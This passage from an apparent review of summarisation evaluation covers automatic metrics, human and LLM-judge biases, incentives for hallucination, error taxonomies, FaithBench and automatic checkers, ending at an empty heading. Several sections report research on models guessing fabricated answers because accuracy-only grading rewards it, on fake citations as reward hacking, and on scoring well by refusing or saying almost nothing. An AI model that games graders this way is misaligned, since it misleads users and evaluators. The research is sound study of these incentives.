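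In this case, the readers' preference for GPT-3's summaries probably agreed with faithfulness, unlike the automatic score. Goyal and colleagues had told the readers to check the facts and mark down false summaries, so they weren't judging style alone. Many of those who disliked BRIO's BBC summaries said it was because they contained misleading or incorrect information, and the researchers themselves rarely found a factual error in GPT-3's summaries.

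BERTScore, a later measure, compares numerical representations of words instead of their spelling, so it gives some credit for synonyms. But it still compares the summary with a reference, and its scores also ranked GPT-3 last of the three on both collections. Many researchers now avoid references by using an LLM judge, usually giving it only the source and the summary.

ROUGE is still common in research papers. *References Matter* (2025) found that 79% of summarisation papers at recent meetings of three major language-technology conferences used it, and 44% used BERTScore. Cost is one reason. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses reference-based scores because human graders and large LLM judges are expensive on big collections. Medical researchers often report ROUGE alongside doctors' ratings, as in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac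 Surgery*.

Some hospital records have no reference summary. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* could therefore compare summaries only with the records themselves, and concluded that scores based on this comparison suit the task poorly. For example, if a record is ten times as long as its summary, and every word of the summary comes from the record, precision is 1 but recall is only 0.1, so the F1 is 0.18, and adding more text from the record would raise it.

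### What human raters miss

People can recognise a paraphrase, but checking a summary against its source takes effort, and a rater asked for one overall score can avoid most of that effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much each kind of error affects such scores. They collected 900 texts, including summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides. Language models wrote most of the texts. One group of paid online workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they liked.

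The researchers then estimated how far each error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while misrepresenting the supplied material and stating something false each lowered it much less. A developer who trains a reward model on such scores therefore trains it to penalize refusals more than misrepresentations of the source.

That analysis assumes the first group found the errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects what raters find. They added hidden instructions that made models write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, and collected 1,500 more texts. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, as a standard of comparison.

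The online workers found too few factual errors and too few inconsistencies. They missed more of them in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. For factual errors the effect was strong enough to reverse a comparison: the workers thought the cautious texts contained more errors than texts written without a special tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. (These results leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.)

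Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Raters may reward confidence, or better texts may simply sound more confident, and the correlation alone can't show which. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence because it shows that raters missed errors in assertive text. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the figures combine summaries with other kinds of writing.

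Training on preferences might make models more assertive, but the evidence is thin. At the same quality rating, Llama 2, trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model that had learned from preference scores in another way, but the two models also differed in many other respects. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), in its review of the causes of hallucination, cites a related bias among raters, who prefer responses that agree with them.

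### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can compare thousands of summaries overnight, but its choices can depend on things unrelated to the source. In a review of earlier studies, *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) lists a preference for longer responses, a tendency to overlook factual errors, and biases towards apparent authority and attractive presentation.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured how a summary's length affects LLM judges' choices. Four language models summarised 200 *Guardian* science articles published between July and October 2025. Four LLM judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, then saw each article with two of its summaries and chose the better one overall. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words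 longer than the loser.

A longer summary may deserve to win because it covers more. To separate the effect of length from that of coverage, Zarei and colleagues had the models rewrite their summaries until each was close to 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words and reported only the count, the target and the difference, so that the feedback would not otherwise influence the content. After the rewrites, the summaries in a pair differed in length by an average of one word, and the longer one won about 57% of decided pairs. Much of the original preference for longer summaries therefore depended on length or on what the extra words said. The experiment can't show how much each contributed, because the rewriting also removed content.

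A judge's preference for longer summaries matters for faithfulness because longer summaries tend to contain more claims. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with five claims has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with seven claims has a 19% chance. A developer who selects models by their wins under such a judge will tend to get longer summaries with more errors, unless the judge also catches the errors.

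Once length was controlled, the order of the two summaries became the main problem. The researchers showed every pair twice, swapping the summaries the second time. When forced to choose, GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict by picking the same position both times on 24% of pairs in its better arrangement. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53% of pairs in its worse arrangement. Choosing at random would reverse the verdict on 50% of pairs.

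In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article. Letting the judge answer "equal" and having it assess each criterion before deciding cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. These figures measure only whether a judge makes the same choice in both orders, which it could do and still be wrong.

Researchers often defend LLM judges by showing that their scores agree with people's, and many use the expert scores in SummEval for this. But the judges and the experts may have been judging different things. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compares the instructions for scoring fluency in three papers that used SummEval. Only one paper's instructions included the definition the experts had used, and they also added "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The experts had also assessed five summaries side by side,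 while LLM judges usually score one at a time or compare two. Agreement with people on an overall score is even weaker evidence about faithfulness. Tests of automatic checkers separately measure how well LLM judges detect inconsistencies.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

In question answering, graders often avoid matters of taste by marking each answer right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to invent answers. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess that has probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

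Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. They choose a threshold *t* and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold.

Suppose a smudge hides the cost of the repairs in a scanned copy of the Bergen news item. A model asked for the cost gives "4 million kroner" a 60% chance of being right.

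| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score for "4 million" | Score for "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or wrong) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for abstaining, but under its instructions "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up information.

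The 2026 version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds a test on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. As a safeguard, the researchers had four leading models from late 2025 answer each question twice, compare the two answers and abstain if they disagreed. The percentages below are based on the published scores. The shares of wrong answers are differences between two scores, so rounding may put them off by a point.

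| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers by about two-thirds, but it would have lowered Gemini's score by ten points on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. When scoring included a penalty of 1 per error, all four models scored higher with the safeguard.

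The experiment shows that accuracy scores can punish a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show whether companies have rejected safeguards for that reason, or how many of today's errors result from it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes but do not separate the two by experiment.

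### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrications begin in pretraining, and that a model would learn to make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. In their account, grading explains only why fabrications persist.

Their proof connects writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from false ones. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen plausible errors. Use the language model as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then

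error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − *V*/*E* − δ

Both kinds of classifier mistake lead to errors in the model's writing. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a relatively high probability and will sometimes write it. If the classifier rejects many true statements, the model has given each of them a low probability. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's total probability on accepted statements differs from their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, so the model's total probability on rejected statements must also be close to their share of the training distribution. The rejected true statements can make up only a little of that total, so false statements make up the rest.

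Birthdays are the simplest example. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny, and nothing about a name indicates the date. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the test set, the model will write false statements at least about 20% of the time. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Capital cities, which appear often, cause few errors. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the later papers extend it to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know".

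The result applies to a model straight from pretraining. Later training can make it abstain, at the cost of a larger δ.

### From exam questions to summaries

A summariser doesn't have to remember Ingrid Dahl's occupation, because the Bergen item says that she runs a café. If the model reads the item correctly, it doesn't matter how often her name appeared in pretraining. The general theorem covers prompts, including those that contain a document, but the bound becomes weak when the document makes supported statements easy to tell from unsupported ones, and in the best case it falls to zero.

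That best case requires a model that can read its source competently. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. A related model that reasons step by step counts such letters reliably, so they attribute the mistake to the model rather than to missing information. A summary that contradicts a clear source resembles this case more than the birthday case. A model that writes that the Bergen authority "has agreed" to compensate businesses already has the information it needs. A penalty for guessing would help only if the model had some signal that it was uncertain.

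Unlike an exam candidate, the summariser can also leave out the smudged cost without leaving a visible blank. If the grader checks only whether the source supports each claim, stating "4 million" brings a 40% risk of failure and no reward, so leaving it out is better at any confidence below 100%. However, a model can also score well under such grading by refusing or by saying almost nothing.

The incentive to guess returns once the grader also rewards completeness. Suppose a checklist awards a point for stating the cost of repairs and deducts nothing for a wrong figure. The smudged item then has the same scores as the first row of the table, so the model should guess. If the checklist also deducts 3 points for a wrong figure, the model should leave the cost out. Developers who grade both coverage and faithfulness are setting such a threshold, even if they haven't calculated it.

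A request can create the same pressure without a checklist. If a clinic's template has a line for the dose of a medicine and the doctor never mentioned one, an empty line looks like unfinished work. The doctor may also have given the dose where the transcript is garbled. In both cases, the model can produce a plausible dose from general knowledge but can't read the right one in the transcript. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that searching for documents, as in retrieval-augmented generation, reduces errors, but that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds no clear answer.

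It is uncertain whether graders of summaries reward completeness this way. Hosking and colleagues' raters penalized refusals more than inconsistencies, which fits the theory, but refusing a whole request is a much more visible failure than leaving out a figure. In Goyal and colleagues' study, readers often ranked T0's CNN summaries last for being too short and missing key points. Yet the GPT-3 summaries they liked best contained fewer names, dates and figures per 100 words than either rival's. Readers evidently wanted the main points and could do without many of the details, which are the riskier part of a summary.

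The argument therefore explains why a summary adds invented details when its source is incomplete better than it explains why a summary contradicts a clear source. Kalai and colleagues did not test it on summaries. To do so, researchers could remove one fact at a time from a set of documents and train otherwise identical models under different penalties. If the theory is right, the models should differ mainly in how they handle the missing facts.

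### Do models have any doubt to act on?

Penalties can work only if a model can distinguish safe claims from risky ones. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that it can't. They say a language model must always produce a next token and has no way to detect when it has gone beyond the facts. In their view, a low probability means that the training text contained few similar patterns and does not measure knowledge. They report that their system avoided all false answers only after they added the Licensing Oracle, an outside program that checks claims against a structured set of facts and makes the system abstain when a claim fails the check.

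Ackermann and Emanuilov's first point isn't enough to show that incentives can't work. They accept that a model can learn to produce "I don't know", which is also a sequence of tokens. To do so at the right time, the model needs only some internal signal that tends to be lower when it is wrong, not human-like doubt. The Oracle's success shows that an outside check can work, but not that incentives can't. The objection is also less discouraging for summaries, because an outside check can compare every claim with the source.

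There is some direct evidence that models have a confidence signal they can use to decide when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Gemma 27B, a Google model, predicted whether it would abstain over 1,000 trials. With no stated threshold, it kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model adjusted to it but gave its own confidence too little weight. One extra percentage point of confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. The four models in the SimpleQA test also abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four did worse without the safeguard than a program that always abstains, according to the scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

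Another objection is that every language model must be wrong on some inputs. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof of this, which applies if the standard is a complete table of correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the 2025 paper, replies that models can abstain. In summarisation, SummEval's baseline, which only copies the start of the article, hardly ever misstated its source. Near-perfect faithfulness is therefore possible, but it is difficult to maintain while choosing and rewording what matters.

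Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties also have a practical weakness, because people rarely tell a model how sure it should be. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract doesn't add that a wrong date would be nine times as bad as a missing one. The developer has to choose a threshold for them, and one that suits a contract may make the model leave too much out of a news summary.

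## Deciding what counts as an inconsistency

People have to decide which claims a source supports before they can count or penalise the unsupported ones. Most claims are easy to judge, but the difficult ones are common enough that two careful groups can examine similar summaries and report very different rates of unsupported claims.

### Checking a summary by hand

Research groups differ in the details, but a careful hand check usually goes like this:

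1. Split the summary into claims.
2. For each claim, find the passage in the source that comes closest to it.
3. Compare the two, and label the claim as supported, a contradiction or an unsupported addition.
4. Have a second person label the same claims independently, then discuss every difference with the source open.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators accept a claim only if all of it is stated or plainly implied in the evidence, including each name, date, number and place. They may not use their own knowledge.

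Here is another invented summary of the Bergen news item:

> Bergen's port authority closed the Solvik footbridge because an inspector found cracks in its steel supports. Repairs will take six weeks. Cafés on the harbour have lost half their customers.

| Claim | Closest passage in the source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The port authority closed the footbridge | It closed the bridge on Monday | Supported |
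| An inspector found cracks in its steel supports | The inspector found cracks in two of the eight | Supported |
| The cracks were the reason for the closure | The closure came "after" the inspector found them | Supported, by inference |
| Repairs will take six weeks | The authority "expects" them to take six weeks | Unsupported addition: more certain than the source |
| Cafés on the harbour have lost half their customers | One café owner said that she had | Unsupported addition: one owner's statement has become a fact about several cafés |

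A second person might object that "after" doesn't strictly mean "because", or that everyone knows a repair time is an estimate. Rereading the source won't settle either point, so they need a rule. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule for its LLM judges that covers the repair time: a summary may be weaker or less certain than its source, but not stronger.

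Splitting the summary first helps, because people who judge a whole summary at once tend to let single errors pass. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge each sentence of summaries that people had already labelled as a whole. On two of four collections, the people's labels matched the average of the sentence judgements better than they matched the strict rule that one bad sentence fails the summary, and this was true for all five models. On the other two collections, it was true for three of the five. A reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five models had judged unfaithful in summaries that people had passed, and found 61 of them unfaithful.

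Splitting text into claims is itself difficult because people don't agree on what a single claim is. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), people and language models split 13 German administrative documents into claims, and their agreement varied widely even after several rounds of detailed guidelines.

Two annotators who agree can also both be wrong. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) found in *STORYSUMM* that several people could approve a summary of a short story while missing errors that were obvious once pointed out. They recommend combining checking methods, because any one method is likely to miss some errors.

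### Classes of error

Knowing what kind of mistake a system makes is more useful for repairing it than knowing only that it made one. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sort errors into seven classes. The examples here use the Bergen item instead of theirs:

| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | What happened | The authority reopened the footbridge. |
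| Entity | Who or what was involved, or its attributes | The city council closed the footbridge. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or certainty | The authority closed the footbridge on Friday. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun or similar word refers to | An inspector found cracks. She has lost half her customers. |
| Discourse link | The order of events, or cause and effect | The authority closed the footbridge, and an inspector then found cracks. |
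| Out of article | The source does not contain the information | The inspector also found frost damage. |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to check | The footbridge closed have shuttle cracks. |

There is no separate class for changed certainty, so "repairs will take six weeks" would be a circumstance error. A wrong number may be an entity error or a circumstance error, depending on what it describes. Later schemes divide these classes further. *LongNovel* (2026), a collection for testing checkers on summaries of novels, has separate classes for numbers, times and causes. *TofuEval* (2024), which covers summaries of dialogue, has one class for opinions stated as facts and another for small shifts in meaning, such as turning a recommendation into a request.

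*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors from many writing tasks into 11 classes. Three concern the supplied text: contradiction, baseless information and omission. The others include ignoring the instructions, contradicting oneself and getting facts about the world wrong. Most of FRANK's classes would count as contradictions in this scheme.

People agree more on whether a sentence is wrong than on what is wrong with it. Pagnoni and colleagues had three trained online workers judge each of 4,942 sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.58. For sentences that all three judged not factual, their agreement on the type of error was 0.39. Agreement was lower in an earlier trial with ratings of whole summaries instead of single sentences.

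The most common type of error has varied by system and dataset. Pagnoni and colleagues studied models from 2020 or earlier and found errors in 43% of CNN/DailyMail summaries, most often in an entity or a coreference. They found errors in 92% of XSum summaries, and unsupported additions were among the most frequent, as expected from XSum's reference summaries. *HALoGEN* (2025) found that newer models seldom make grammatical errors. For the more capable ones, 83% of the summary errors it examined came from misreading the source and 17% from adding outside information.

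Ding and colleagues found nearly the reverse. About 15% of the sentences they examined were unfaithful, and the large majority of these were additions rather than contradictions. The two studies used different models and documents, but they also defined the categories differently. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, five holes-in-one on a single day of golf equalled a record, but the summary credited the record to one player's two holes-in-one. They labelled this an addition because nothing in the source rules it out. It could equally count as a misreading, since every piece of it comes from the source.

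### Inference, background knowledge and stronger wording

Ding and colleagues count a sentence as faithful if the source either states or implies it. In their collection, the source stated 61% of sentences and only implied another 13%. Other groups draw the line elsewhere. One passage in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of minority students at the University of Mississippi and the number of countries its international students come from, and a summary calls the student body diverse. Bao and colleagues think this is reasonable but still label it a harmless kind of hallucination, because the passage doesn't assess diversity.

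Claims about causes are especially hard to label. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) lists inferring a cause the source does not state as one reason a sentence may have no clear label. The "because" in the Bergen summary is a mild case, since inspectors look for cracks to decide whether a bridge is safe. Writing that Ingrid Dahl lost customers because of the shuttle bus would be a more serious one.

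Whether a summary seems consistent with its source can depend on the reader's background knowledge. One of the golf articles reported that Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary reported that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would recognize the paraphrase, but a reader who doesn't know that Masters winners receive a green jacket might think the claim was invented. Ding and colleagues label such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that the source supports them only when combined with outside knowledge. The annotator must cite a reliable web page for the missing fact. About 9% of sentences received this label, so counting them as inconsistencies can change a result considerably.

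A sentence may also have two readings. One summary in the collection mentioned a factory's relocation "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The date could refer to the protests, which the source supports, or to the relocation, which it doesn't. Ding and colleagues labelled fewer than 1% of sentences ambiguous in this way.

Paraphrase that strengthens a claim is easy to miss because the words look familiar. Bao and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the source says that people believed the Earth was flat, and the summary says that it was flat. In the second, the source says that penguins cannot fly, and the summary says that no birds can. Researchers have measured the second kind of change, from a narrow finding to a broad one, in summaries of scientific papers. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), another scheme for dialogue, also covers exaggeration and questions rewritten as statements.

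The schemes conflict outright over reported speech. If a summary of the Bergen item said "Ingrid Dahl has lost half her customers" without attributing the claim to her, Ding and colleagues would accept it, because they treat a quotation from a named source as reliable. *DIAL-SUMMER*'s definitions would make it an error, because the speaker may be mistaken and the summary would then present the mistake as fact. The stricter rule seems better for a witness statement or a medical consultation, where who said something can matter as much as what they said.

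### When every sentence is supported

Another summary of the Bergen item might read, "An inspector found cracks in two supports of the Solvik footbridge. The port authority expects repairs to take six weeks." The source supports both sentences, but a reader could easily conclude that the bridge is still open.

Xu and colleagues treat omission as an error only when the task calls for a complete and accurate account of the input. For example, a model asked to correct the spelling of a sentence about a dog barking at its foe returns "The dog barked loudly," leaving out the foe. This test is too strict for summaries, which are meant to leave things out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) uses a narrower test, counting only the omission of a decision, qualification, number or condition that readers need to understand the source's meaning. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public statements, similarly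 defines a message as misleading to the extent that it encourages a different interpretation from the one the evidence warrants, whether or not each statement in it is true.

A hand check for omissions therefore has to start from the source. The checker lists the source's decisions, conditions and qualifications and notes which are missing from the summary. For each missing one, the checker considers whether knowing it would change what a reader does. In the Bergen item, the closure clearly would, but the shuttle's twenty-minute interval probably would not.

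*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examined headlines and other news previews and found that misleading omissions changed the perspective but seldom the topic. Most often some background was missing, and restoring it was often enough to prevent the wrong conclusion. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), models retold real events as summaries and as stories told by an assigned narrator. The summaries dropped content and lost attribution more often than the stories did. The study's judges found more than half of the selective omissions they detected justified for the assigned narrator, so not every omission should count as an error.

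*COVERAGE-TRACE* tries to automate the search for omissions. It replaces one fact in the source with alternatives and measures whether a model then assigns the same summary a lower probability. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact. But the method became much worse at identifying which facts a summary depends on when the researchers reworded the source without changing its meaning. Most checkers test only whether the source supports what the summary contains, so their error rates exclude misleading omissions.

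### FaithBench

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench around these borderline cases. They started with source texts and summaries from a public leaderboard of summarisation errors run by Vectara, a company where several of them work. They chose ten models from eight families, mostly small and cheap ones. They kept an article only if five automatic checkers, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as LLM judges, disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. After removing articles that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of sport, they had 75 articles and 750 summaries. Most of the articles are about 100 to 400 words long, and some combine unrelated people or things with similar names to trick a model into confusing them.

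Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every doubtful passage in the summaries with one of three labels:

- **Unwanted:** a clear inconsistency that readers would not welcome, either a contradiction or an addition that is neither inferable nor factual.
- **Benign:** a clear inconsistency that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, such as "Joe Biden" where the source has only "President Biden".
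- **Questionable:** a case on which people may reasonably differ, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes.

At least two people labelled each summary, first alone and then after a discussion in which they didn't have to agree. In the first round, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, it was 0.749 with two classes, consistent and unwanted, and 0.679 with benign as a third class. It fell to 0.582 when questionable was the third class and benign counted as consistent. For comparison, two annotators of *LongNovel* reached 0.902 on whether a summary contained a hallucination, but they saw each flawed summary beside a sound one, and many of the flaws had been inserted deliberately.

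Each summary took the most severe label that any annotator had given to any part of it, with unwanted the most severe, then questionable, then benign. These are the percentages of each model's 75 summaries that count as inconsistent under three definitions:

| Model | Unwanted only | With questionable | With questionable and benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
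| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0 | 54.7 | 68.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 66.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 65.3 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| Command-R | 68.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3 | 77.3 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Average | 56.5 | 66.8 | 76.7 |

Counting all cases instead of only the unwanted ones raises the average by 20 points for the same summaries and changes the order of the models. Claude-3.5-Sonnet falls from a tie for third place to seventh, because it often added background that the annotators found harmless. Someone who wants a helpful explanation and someone who needs a strict record could reasonably choose different models from this table. But small differences mean little, since the four points between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo amount to three summaries.

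These models are now outdated, and the figures did not describe ordinary use even when the models were current. The researchers deliberately picked articles whose summaries the checkers disagreed about, and the best checker they tested then reached a balanced accuracy of only 62%. Using the harshest label from any annotator also produces higher rates than a majority vote would.

Ding and colleagues reused FaithBench's articles, except for very short or self-contradictory ones, and applied their own labels. They added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries and 2,044 sentences. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful and another 16% depended on outside knowledge or were ambiguous, so its rate is about 6% or 22%, depending on whether the second group counts. Only 3% of Claude-3.5-Sonnet's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 48% of its summaries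 in FaithBench.

Their labels are also open to dispute. An outside reader corrected dozens of mistakes that remained after the work of two annotators, a review of each label and a comparison with five LLM judges.

### Claims, sentences or whole summaries

Part of the gap between 3% and 48% comes from whether errors are counted by claim, sentence or summary. The first Bergen summary in this section had errors in two of its five claims and two of its three sentences, so its inconsistency rate is 40% by claim, 67% by sentence and 100% by summary. The claim rate also depends on how finely the sentences are split. If the claim about the inspector became four claims (there was an inspector, who found cracks, in the supports, which are steel), the summary would have errors in two of eight claims, or 25%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a language model split each sentence of the dialogue summaries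 into 4.7 claims on average.

Suppose that each claim is wrong with probability *c*, independently of the others, and that a summary has *n* claims. The probability *S* that the summary contains at least one error is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

With *c* at 1% and ten claims, *S* is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. To go from a summary rate back to a claim rate, use

*c* = 1 − (1 − *S*)^(1/*n*)

If 8.7% of ten-claim summaries contain an error, about 0.9% of their claims are wrong. The same two rates look very different at other lengths:

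| Claims per summary | Summaries with an error, if 1% of claims are wrong | Claims that are wrong, if 8.7% of summaries have an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.2% |

A model that writes long summaries can make more reliable individual claims than a terse one and still rank below it on a leaderboard that counts inconsistent summaries rather than inconsistent claims.

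These conversions assume that errors are independent, but errors may well cluster. A model that confuses two people early in a summary may attach several facts to the wrong one, and a garbled source can make many claims wrong at once. Suppose each summary has ten claims and 1% of all claims are wrong. If the wrong claims were concentrated in summaries where every claim was wrong, only 1% of summaries would be inconsistent. If no summary had more than one error, 10% would be inconsistent. Assuming independence gives 9.6%, near the top of that range. Conversely, if 8.7% of summaries are inconsistent, anywhere from 0.87% to 8.7% of claims could be wrong, so the converted figure of 0.9% is close to the most favourable reading.

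Some evidence suggests that unfaithful sentences cluster only weakly, at least in short summaries. Ding and colleagues tested whether an unfaithful sentence made later ones more likely to be unfaithful, and found no clear effect on any of the next four sentences. The margins of error overlapped, so a moderate effect is still possible.

Summaries in Ding and colleagues' collection average about five sentences. If Claude-3.5-Sonnet's summaries were typical, a 3% rate of inconsistent sentences could make at most 15% of its summaries inconsistent, even if each of those sentences fell in a different summary. Counting summaries instead of sentences therefore can't fully explain the 48% figure. The rest of the difference must come from the choice of articles, the definitions and FaithBench's rule of taking the harshest label.

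The formula also assumes that every claim is equally risky, which is doubtful in long summaries. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models write summaries up to 30% as long as their sources, then split the summaries into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 with an automatic checker. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised Wikipedia text of about 8,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Scores for three of the four models fell this way, but Mistral 7B's mostly did not. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered, so the decline isn't simply due to how summaries end.

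For models like Llama, a claim rate measured on short summaries will probably be too low for long ones.

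## Automatic checkers and the errors they make

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so most published inconsistency rates come from automatic checkers. A checker compares a summary with its source and either passes it as consistent or flags it as inconsistent. It can make a mistake by passing an inconsistent summary or by flagging a consistent one. Sensitivity is the share of inconsistent summaries that it flags, and specificity is the share of consistent summaries that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. If 5% of summaries were inconsistent, a checker that passed everything would be right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

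### Entailment classifiers

To check a summary, an entailment classifier takes the source as its premise and the summary as its hypothesis. Most early classifiers had learned from pairs of single sentences, and a news article is much longer than that. SummaC, a checker from 2022, gets around the problem in three steps:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Score every pair of one source sentence and one summary sentence, and keep the best score for each summary sentence.
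3. Average those best scores, in the simplest version, and compare the average with a cut-off.

The second sentence of summary B of the Bergen item falsely says that the port authority has agreed to compensate local businesses. If that sentence got a best score of 0.05 and the first sentence got 0.95, the average would be 0.50. If the summary instead had four sound sentences scoring 0.95 each alongside the false one, the average would be 0.77, and the summary would pass most cut-offs. Using the lowest score instead of the average would catch the error, but one wrongly low score would then fail a sound summary.

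Comparing single sentences also fails when the support for a claim is spread over several source sentences. Checking the claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out requires both his date of birth and the release date. AlignScore therefore compares each summary sentence with longer chunks of the source. Its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from seven existing language tasks.

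Labelled errors were scarce, so MiniCheck's developers had a large language model write them and trained small models on the results. A later version with 7 billion parameters was trained on only 35,000 examples. The open version of Vectara's checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), has just 110 million parameters. Vectara keeps most details of its training confidential.

These classifiers need little computing power, but *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) points out that they can miss errors that stay on the source's topic. One example is a summary that says "agreed" where the source says "has not yet decided".

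### Questions and answers

Another method uses a program to write questions from the summary, such as "What has the authority agreed to do for local businesses?" A model then answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. If the answers differ, such as "compensate them" from the summary and "it has not decided" from the source, the checker lowers the summary's score.

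Unlike a single probability, the mismatch shows a person where to look. But each of the method's three steps can go wrong. The program may not generate a question about the false detail, the model may answer incorrectly from the source, and the comparison may treat two wordings of the same answer as different.

### Language models as checkers

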